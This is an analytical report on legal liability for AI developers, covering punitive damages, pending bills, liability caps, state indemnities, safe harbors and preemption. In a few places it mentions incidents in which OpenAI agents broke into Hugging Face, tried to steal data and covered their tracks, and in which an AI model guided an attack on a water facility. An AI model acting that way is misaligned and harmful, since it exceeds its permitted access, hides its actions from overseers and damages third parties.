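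The awards depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. In the $10 trillion example, a jury that thought the disaster ten times as likely would award $100 billion, while one that thought the smaller accident ten times as likely would award $1 billion. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on a guess about how large the risk is. He adds that a jury can guess better than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This reply is only partly convincing, because a jury has to choose a dollar amount, whereas a regulator can order a cheap precaution without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in 100,000.

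### Would developers prevent only the small accidents?

Weil's plan relies on small accidents that happen before a catastrophe and have the same cause. He concedes that it would work badly if such accidents were rare, or if the cheapest way to prevent them did little to prevent the catastrophe.

In the $10 trillion example, suppose the developer can either buy a $1 million patch that prevents the smaller accident but leaves the disaster just as likely, or do $4 million of deeper work that halves both risks. The patch removes all $10 million of the developer's expected punitive damages, while the deeper work removes only half, so the developer buys the patch. This also removes the warning that the smaller accident would have given. The developer then has no financial reason to do the deeper work, although that would still prevent $5 million of expected harm.

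Weil would reduce this problem by having courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Here the cheapest way is the patch, which would not have made the catastrophe less likely, so the court would award none. The developer would gain almost nothing by hiding the warning but would still have no reason to do the deeper work. Weil says there is no strong reason to expect either problem, but that is not evidence that they are rare.

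Recent incidents suggest that warnings do occur. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a Senate hearing. But Weil's plan also needs a victim who can sue. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the same hearing about an AI model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, in an attack that involved more than 2,800 login attempts. If an attack like that injures nobody, there is no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

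A developer facing a $10 billion award might also conceal an accident or settle quietly before a court could rule. Victims would have a strong reason to sue, since even a small injury could bring millions in damages, but the developer usually holds the evidence. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately but, Eastland reports, did not specify the consequences for companies that didn't.

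### Do the courts allow such awards?

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in an AI accident. Weil argues that state courts created this requirement and can drop it, or a legislature can remove it.

The constitutional limit is harder to remove, because it binds legislatures too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The $10 billion award above is 200 times the $50 million of actual harm, and the award in Weil's clinical trial has the same ratio.

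Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), for instance, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, and the lead opinion considered how much damage the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the lawsuit, so the current Court would probably reject awards as large as Weil proposes. A statute that announced the formula in advance would at least give developers fair notice, which is one of the Court's concerns.

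### Bankruptcy, lost benefits and competition from abroad

The largest technology companies could survive a $10 billion award, but a start-up with $500 million could not. Because the start-up can't lose more than it has, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the award costs it only $500,000 on average, a twentieth of the $10 million it should bear. Punitive damages would therefore put the least pressure on developers with the fewest assets.

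To address this, Weil would require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get coverage from an insurer or enough capital from investors could not release the model. He sees this as a benefit because it puts a more cautious decision-maker in charge. However, Trout estimates that the market would supply at most about $500 million in coverage, so insurers might turn away a safe developer simply because they couldn't judge how safe it was. California and New York also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to make an exception.

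Another objection is that AI benefits many people who never pay for it. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring $500 million of benefits to other people and cause $200 million of expected harm. Society would gain $400 million from its release. A strictly liable developer would lose $100 million, so it would not release the model, while a careful developer under a negligence rule would.

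Weil replies that the government should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, any subsidy above $100 million would be enough. Letting developers ignore the harm subsidizes dangerous models more than safe ones. He also expects that developers facing liability would usually make a model safer rather than abandon it. These are good answers if the government can recognize valuable models and pays for them. Strict liability without the subsidies would discourage developers from building some models worth having.

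Liability might also push development abroad. Roll Call reported that Republicans at the Senate hearing on rogue agents, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, warned against falling behind China. A developer that moved could still be sued in American courts over harm done in the United States, but a winning plaintiff might collect only what a court could seize. Weil accepts that liability does not solve this problem on its own. He suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

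### Developers that release their weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and remove its safety restrictions. The developer can't monitor what people do with the model or take it back, so strict liability may seem to punish the developer for decisions it can't control. 葉 mentions a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open-weight models strengthen defenses and increase transparency.

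The developer controls whether to release the model, and strict liability is meant to influence that choice. Weil thinks that if a terrorist group built a biological weapon with a modified version of a Meta model, courts could plausibly hold Meta liable. Liability would be a heavy burden on developers that give their models away, because they have no customers from whom to recover the cost.

Some harms from open releases are too indirect for any court to make the developer pay. Weil imagines that Chinese laboratories learn from an open Meta model, that their progress pressures OpenAI to hurry, and that OpenAI then releases a system that causes harm. Weil accepts that governments may therefore need to regulate open releases directly.

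### Should tort law lead, or fill the gaps?

In 2024, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the AI policy researchers Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments put meaningful regulation in place. As Weil summarizes their reasons, tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms, it develops too slowly to keep up with AI, and the threat of damages won't restrain a developer that irrationally ignores the danger. Tort law also does little about harms such as election disinformation. They worried that strict liability in particular would hold back innovation.

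Weil agrees about disinformation but disputes most of the rest. He argues that a legislature could set the liability rule before any accident, and that developers would respond because they expected to pay, without waiting for a verdict. Compulsory insurance would restrain developers that underestimate the danger. He also argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, because regulators know less than developers and would make some rules too strict and others too lax. He says developers that expected to be liable would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway.

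That last argument fails for a developer that can't pay for its worst accident. In the earlier $50 billion example, the company with $10 billion refused to do $200 million of worthwhile safety work even under strict liability. A regulator could order the work. Weil's punitive damages and insurance requirement are meant to solve this problem, but the damages face serious constitutional obstacles, and insurers sell very little of the cover that developers would need.

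The two sides are closer than Weil's title suggests. He accepts that developers may be unable to keep out hackers backed by foreign governments, so he would allow some security rules and direct government help. His insurance requirement, which he calls a hybrid of liability and regulation, would also work much like a license, because an insurer would decide who may release a model.

His case is strongest for accidents that a developer can afford to pay for and that nobody yet knows how to prevent. A regulator can't require a precaution that doesn't exist, but a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for one. For a catastrophe that no developer could pay for, van der Merwe and his co-authors have the better argument under current law. Known precautions, such as securing a model against theft, are worth requiring even if nobody could collect damages.

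### What would the four bills change?

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, sponsored by Durbin and Hawley, would void some contract terms and create a federal version of product liability for AI. PolicyRisk lists a third sponsor, Peter Welch, who joined in March 2026. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

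Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers only hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide whether the old strict liability rule for dynamite applies to AI.

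| | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act draft | AI Agent Accountability Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers; deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it | Developers | Developers and operators of AI agents | Frontier developers that helped create the model |
| Standard | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects | Strict liability | Developers: lacking reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operators: knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage | Strict liability |
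| Harms covered | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, emotional distress, "distortion of a person's behavior" | Harm caused by AI, including to third parties | Damage and loss from hacking | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who may sue | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | People harmed by AI | Federal and state attorneys general; the law it amends already lets victims sue | Anyone who suffers the harm; the state attorney general |
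| Status | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Draft, October 2026 | Introduced in the Senate, fall 2026 | Model bill, July 2026 |

*The main terms of four proposals on AI liability.*

The AI LEAD Act is less strict than it first appears, because a claimant who says that a system was badly designed must normally prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. That brings back the technical question Weil wants courts to avoid. A separate clause, which doesn't mention alternative designs, makes developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if they "exercised all possible care". Claimants would rely on that clause. Developers would reply that courts should read the alternative-design requirement into it, because otherwise no claimant would use the provision that contains the requirement.

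Other clauses help claimants more clearly. If an accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a jury could infer a defect without identifying the flaw. Breaking a safety rule would make the product defective, but following the rules would not protect the developer. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, as long as the claimant sued afterwards. Before offering a product in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers.

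The Act defines AI so broadly that it could cover much ordinary software as well as frontier models. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy, and highlights the liability for emotional distress and distorted behavior. Courts would have to decide what counts as distorted behavior. The sponsors reply, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the Act leaves companies free to innovate because it doesn't tell them what steps to take. The Act's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who would gain work from it.

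Accounts of the Hawley–Murphy bill differ on how careless a developer must be to be liable. Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described it as covering "reckless design", which would normally mean that the developer consciously ignored a serious risk. 葉 describes the easier test in the table, a lack of reasonable safeguards. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be both criminal and civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison might deter managers whose company has too little money to pay damages. But it would be harsh to imprison someone for inadequate safeguards when experts still disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

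The Hugging Face intrusion shows why these details matter. Under the test that 葉 describes, prosecutors would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, so it knew they could hack, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The AI LEAD Act covers financial loss, which would remove one of Hugging Face's main obstacles, but it lets individuals sue, and a court might decide that a company is not an individual. Its test is also whether a product was safe when sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not released these models. The ARCH Act covers development and training, so testing would probably count, but the harm was far below its thresholds.

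Those thresholds make the ARCH Act almost the opposite of Weil's plan. Weil would charge developers most heavily after small accidents, because they can pay for them, while the ARCH Act applies only to very large ones. If a model killed 99 people and did no other qualifying harm, the developer would owe nothing under the Act, although victims could still sue for negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before releasing them. It probably would for a company like Alphabet, which could pay for a $50 billion accident. But the incentive remains far too weak for the company with only $10 billion, and the ARCH Act neither requires insurance nor adds punitive damages to make up the difference.

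The Act is stricter than Weil requires in other ways. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect their full damages from the richest one. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a modification that it neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. This exception may not help open-weight developers much, since they release their weights knowing that people will modify them.

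The ARCH Act also has a gap where a catastrophe might be quite likely. It applies only to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold each state could change, and to companies under common control with them. An independent company that had never done a training run that large would owe nothing under the Act, even if its virus-designing model helped to kill many people.

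## Should governments cap, waive or back AI developers' liability?

Some proposals would reduce what AI developers owe, usually in return for something. A law modeled on nuclear liability law would cap their liability but make victims' claims easier to win. A state indemnity would use public money to cover losses that nobody else can pay. A safe harbor would protect developers from lawsuits if they met stated safety conditions. In 2026, people in Washington argued about several kinds of exemption at once, often without saying which one they meant.

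### A nuclear-style bargain

In his 2024 paper on the lessons of nuclear power, Trout proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the cost of the damage, the way the model failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). A frontier developer's liability for these events would have three features:

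- Strict: the developer would pay however careful it had been. It could still object that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.
- Exclusive: only the developer would be liable to third parties, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model.
- Capped: the developer would owe nothing above a fixed limit, but would have to carry insurance.

Victims would gain a simpler claim and an insured defendant, much as they did under the Price-Anderson Act. Trout's definition is better than the nuclear one in one respect, because it includes near misses. People harmed in an AI near miss similar to Three Mile Island would therefore get easier rules for their claims, which Three Mile Island's neighbors did not get under the Act.

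Trout gives three reasons for the cap. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above them takes little from victims. Insurers need to know the most they could lose, and without a cap premiums would be prohibitive. Frontier AI may also bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, which is a reason to keep insurance affordable.

### Would a cap above $200 billion change anything?

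Trout also argues that a cap much greater than about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful. He assumes that, for rare disasters, a larger potential bill barely increases spending on safety.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and safety work would halve that chance. The work would save society $500 million a year on average. Under strict liability, what it saves the developer depends on the developer's assets and the cap:

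| Developer's assets | Saving with no cap | Saving with a $200 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | 5 |
| $200 billion | 100 | 100 |
| $500 billion | 250 | 100 |
| $1 trillion | 500 | 100 |

*Expected yearly saving to the developer from halving the risk, in millions of dollars, without insurance.*

The cap makes no difference to a developer with $200 billion or less. For the richest developer, it removes the financial reason to do any safety work that costs between $100 million and $500 million a year. Trout is right only if no useful precautions fall in that range. It seems likelier that some do, because a developer can always test a model for another month or hire more people to guard it against theft. Trout could still be right if nobody knows how to make models much safer at any price. The question mattered only for a few technology giants when Trout wrote, but it matters more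 now that investors value Anthropic at close to $1 trillion.

Withdrawing a model can also be the right response to liability. Suppose the same model is worth $700 million a year to its developer and customers, and the safety work isn't available. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so using the model loses society $300 million a year before counting any benefits to other people. A developer that could pay $1 trillion would withdraw the model if its liability were unlimited. With a $200 billion cap, it would expect to pay only $200 million a year and would keep the model running. The cap leads to the better decision only if the model benefits other people by more than $300 million a year.

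A $200 billion cap would also be far higher than any insurance the developer could buy. The $2 billion policy that Trout later suggested requiring would cover only 1 percent of it. If insurers sold $200 billion of cover at the premiums he expects, it would cost $12 billion to $20 billion a year. A developer with $10 billion could never pay enough in damages to reach the cap, so the $2 billion policy would matter more.

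### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A radiation release can be traced to one reactor and its operator, whereas an AI disaster might involve a developer, a business that connected the model to its systems, and a criminal who misused it. Price-Anderson puts the cost on the operator and protects the manufacturer. Trout proposes nearly the opposite. He would make the developer pay and protect the businesses that run the model, because he considers the developer the least-cost avoider. But a power company decides whether to let an AI agent control its grid, and exclusive developer liability would remove one reason for the company to be cautious. The developer has even less control over how the model is used once it has released the weights.

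Reactor owners owe at most $166 million per reactor after an accident. If six AI developers had to raise $198 billion on top of a $2 billion insurance policy, each would owe $33 billion. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a flaw that harmed 10,000 businesses over six months counts as one accident under one cap or as 10,000 accidents.

A reactor accident usually does most of its damage in the country that licensed the reactor, and many countries have agreed by treaty which courts will hear claims from abroad. No such treaty covers AI. If a model disabled hospitals in France, an American cap on liability would not bind a French court, and the EU's new product liability directive no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries. An insurer could therefore face claims well above the American cap.

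Another problem is that AI models change much faster than nuclear reactors, so a fixed liability cap or a fixed definition of a critical occurrence could soon be out of date. Reactors run for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn how they fail. Even with that slower technology, Congress let inflation erode the nuclear cap for decades.

Trout also hopes that AI developers would police one another as nuclear utilities do. He recounts that after a utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC and got the chief executive removed. He attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation. But AI companies face only a weak threat of federal regulation, and they compete for the same customers.

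The cap would also do less to encourage investment than it did in 1957, because AI developers have already invested enormous sums without one. The better argument for a cap today is the political one that developers might accept strict liability and compulsory insurance more readily if the same law limited their total liability.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), considers losses too large for any private insurer. It proposes that the government indemnify AI developers, without letting them opt out, and charge each a fee based on the risk it creates.

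In the trillion-dollar example, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million if the developer did the safety work that halves the risk. Even a developer with only $10 billion in assets would therefore save $500 million a year by doing that work, compared with $5 million without the scheme. A free guarantee would not create this incentive.

The hard part is estimating the risk, which is also Weil's objection to taxing AI. Trout's answer is to survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian truth serum. It works like this:

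1. Each expert chooses an answer, for example that the yearly risk is above 1 in 1,000.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.
3. An answer earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The bonus is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the average predicted share. If 40 percent choose an answer and the group predicted 25 percent, the ratio is 1.6 and the bonus is positive. If only 15 percent choose it, the bonus is negative.

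The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high usually expects that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to earn the most by answering honestly.

This works best with many independent respondents who care only about the bonus. Frontier developers employ many of the people who know most about their models, and a developer would save $500 million a year if the survey halved its estimated risk. No realistic bonus could match that. The government could give less weight to answers from developers' employees, but would then lose some of the inside knowledge the survey is meant to collect.

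Honest experts also disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance within the next decade at no more than 10 percent.

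These differences would change the fees enormously. Suppose the government valued each of about 340 million American lives at $10 million and ignored deaths elsewhere. The superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, would imply fees of about $170 billion a year for the whole industry. A 10 percent risk over a decade would imply about $34 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American economy. The lower fee would drive out most developers, and the higher one would amount to a ban. An indemnity for extinction would never pay anyone, so for that risk the scheme would be a tax. It looks more practical for disasters that society would survive.

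Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through quadratic financing, a formula for how much public money to add to private contributions. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the square roots add up to 4,000, so the project receives $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that many developers find useful. But a company could cheat by splitting $4 million among four subsidiaries, so officials would have to check who was really paying.

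Politicians may also be reluctant to charge the full price. The federal flood insurance program has long charged many homeowners too little for their risk, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt to the Treasury. If the fees fell too low, the scheme would become the free guarantee it was meant to replace.

### What did Sam Altman say about a government backstop?

In a podcast interview published in November 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the government's role in insuring AI, drawing a comparison with nuclear power. Altman said he thought the government would end up as the insurer of last resort because AI's economic impact was likely to be so large, but he didn't expect it to write policies as it might for nuclear plants.

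The remark drew attention because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the same week that the government might "backstop" loans for the company's computing infrastructure. She then retracted the suggestion. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said that the podcast comment was about catastrophes, such as someone using AI to coordinate a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

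Altman was making a prediction rather than asking for an indemnity. But if developers expect the government to pay their debts after a disaster, and not just help the victims, that expectation creates the charity hazard that Trout's fees are meant to avoid.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out rescuing developers in September 2026, telling CNBC that the government could not absolve the laboratories and take responsibility itself, Pringle reports. That promise would be harder to keep after a disaster. Japan rescued the owner of the Fukushima plant within months of the accident, and a government that depended on one company's models to run hospitals and banks would face similar pressure.

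### Safe harbors in return for safety measures

A negligence rule requires developers to take reasonable care but doesn't specify in advance what that means. A safe harbor gives them more certainty, because courts must reject some or all claims against a company that meets its stated conditions. This could persuade developers to adopt precautions that liability alone would not, and protect careful ones from juries that judge too harshly after an accident. It also takes compensation away from victims, so the conditions must do enough good to justify that loss.

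The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later worked briefly in the Trump White House, proposed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers. Developers could join voluntarily, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm from customers' misuse of their models. The protection would not cover recklessness or deceit. The government would review the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

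Private bodies could hire experts and update their standards faster than Congress can pass laws. But they would compete for developers' business, and a developer might choose the least demanding one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling. The power to revoke a private body's license helps only if the government can tell that the body is too lenient before a disaster happens.

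Several bills have offered related protection:

| Proposal | Who sets the conditions | Who checks them | Claims it would limit | Does it protect developers if a model causes harm on its own? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, under government review | Harm from customers' misuse | No | Proposal, 2025 |
| California SB 813, early version | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | The same bodies | Injury and property damage from certified AI | Apparently yes | Stalled in 2025 |
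| Federal RISE Act | Congress | Courts, after someone sues | Errors when professionals use AI to serve clients | Only within professional services | Introduced June 2025; not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The state legislature | Mostly the developer itself | Catastrophic harm | Yes | Introduced in 2026; Illinois enacted a different AI law |

*Four proposals for safe harbors.*

SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, resembled Ball's plan but offered broader protection. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defense to claims for injury or property damage, whether or not a customer had misused the model.

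Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is much narrower. Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to interpret a scan, and the tool misses a tumor. The developer would be immune if it had published documents describing the model's design, testing and limits, and had not acted recklessly or dishonestly. The patient could still sue the doctor. The argument for this is that a doctor can check the tool's work and refuse to rely on it. That is less convincing if the tool detects patterns that no doctor could check, because the liability then falls on someone who can't prevent the error.

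SB 3444 offered developers the most protection and required the least in return. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by accepting EU safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026).

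A merely careless developer would therefore have been better off causing a larger disaster. It could owe the full amount if its model did $900 million of property damage, but would owe nothing if the damage was $1.1 billion. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act uses nearly the same thresholds for the opposite purpose, making developers strictly liable once the harm is large enough.

SB 3444's conditions were also close to duties that developers already have or soon will have. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that involve transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the bill, victims would have given up their claims largely in exchange for documents that developers had to publish anyway.

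The bill's "critical harms" also included disasters in which a model acted without meaningful human direction and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Ball's framework leaves developers liable in such cases, which makes more sense. With a safe harbor for misuse, there is at least a criminal to blame, even if the criminal can't pay. When a model causes harm on its own, the developer is usually the party that could best have prevented it, and nobody yet knows which published safety measures would be enough.

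### When does federal preemption become immunity?

Congress can also limit liability by preempting (overriding) state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, a federal statute could remove victims' claims without mentioning immunity.

Supporters want a single national rule. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must replace the patchwork of state laws because it is costly and confusing. This argument is stronger for safety rules than for compensation. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, but it can pay different amounts to people injured in different states, as carmakers do.

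Whether a federal law that overrides state rules also blocks tort suits depends heavily on its exact wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal boating statute that overrode any state "law or regulation" on safety equipment still allowed tort suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute barring states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices blocked claims over a federally approved catheter. A clause that appears to restrict only state regulators can therefore also bar victims' suits, unless Congress expressly preserves them.

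Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed combining preemption with a federal "duty of care". Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes the main terms:

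- Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons.

The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

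In tort law, a company owes a duty of care to the people it might hurt, and they can sue if it breaches that duty. The reported terms of the Senate AI bill gave enforcement power to the government and included no right for victims to sue. If the final law had also blocked state tort claims, people injured by an AI-designed weapon might have had no claim against the developer. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published a text, so no one could tell whether "laws" included tort law.

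The power to block a model has an advantage over liability, because it works even if the developer could never pay for a disaster. Congress could create that power and still let victims sue. The nuclear industry has been subject to both. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state jury from awarding punitive damages against a company that had contaminated a worker with plutonium.

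*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the November elections. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan released her draft of the CLAIM Act the same day, four months after she and Obernolte proposed preemption.

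### What exemption did the laboratories ask for?

On September 15, 2026, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that Congress should refuse. He said the laboratories wanted to slow down together in return for "a waiver on liability", according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

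Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a slowdown. Wright quotes him as writing that "for antitrust reasons" the government should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts treat some agreements to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for them, and a joint pause could look like one. Amodei's waiver would have let companies discuss safety without that risk, but it would not have stopped someone injured by a model from suing its developer.

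Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had supported the liability shield in Illinois several months earlier. But that was a state bill, and OpenAI had not made a federal shield a condition for slowing down. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said in September that the company didn't think it needed an antitrust waiver.

An antitrust waiver that lets companies discuss safety in private could also give them a chance to agree to delay products, raise prices or keep out rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of the request for a waiver. Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, accused the companies of seeking a cartel. Officials could reduce the risk of collusion by attending the meetings or limiting the topics, but Amodei wrote that the government didn't need to take part.

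Refusing to exempt AI developers from liability also does less for safety than Bessent suggested, because he proposed no new liability. Refusing is better than granting an exemption with nothing in return, but it does not fill the gaps in existing law.

On September 29 the White House instead obtained a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the agreement focuses on independent audits and internal controls. It gives victims no new claim, but it might help some of them, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent could consider the precautions the developer had publicly endorsed. Amodei again asked Congress for binding rules in the autumn, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again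 Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the request was poorly received outside Anthropic.

### The White House's November advice

The administration did move toward one kind of exemption. At a private meeting on November 12, officials from the president's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland calls this a turnaround because the same task force had threatened developers with consequences in October if they failed to report incidents.

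Accounts differ on who would benefit. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies to report what their models have done. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS newsletter, describes protection for companies, such as critical infrastructure operators, that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks, and says agencies should be flexible with companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Both accounts could be right if the advice covers anyone who reports.

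A hospital that an AI agent has hacked may hide the attack because it fears a fine for weak security, and a temporary amnesty could encourage it to share useful information. But if the developer's own agent did the hacking, forgiving the developer also removes part of the penalty for causing the incident. For developers, the amnesty could waive penalties for late or incomplete reports but keep those for the underlying carelessness.

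Regulatory liability covers fines and other action by government agencies. Neither account describes any protection from private lawsuits, so a company that reported an incident could still supply evidence to the people it had harmed. That may deter some companies from reporting, whatever the agencies promise. Aviation offers a compromise that preserves victims' claims. Federal law bars lawsuits for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash, but claimants can still use the facts its investigators collect.
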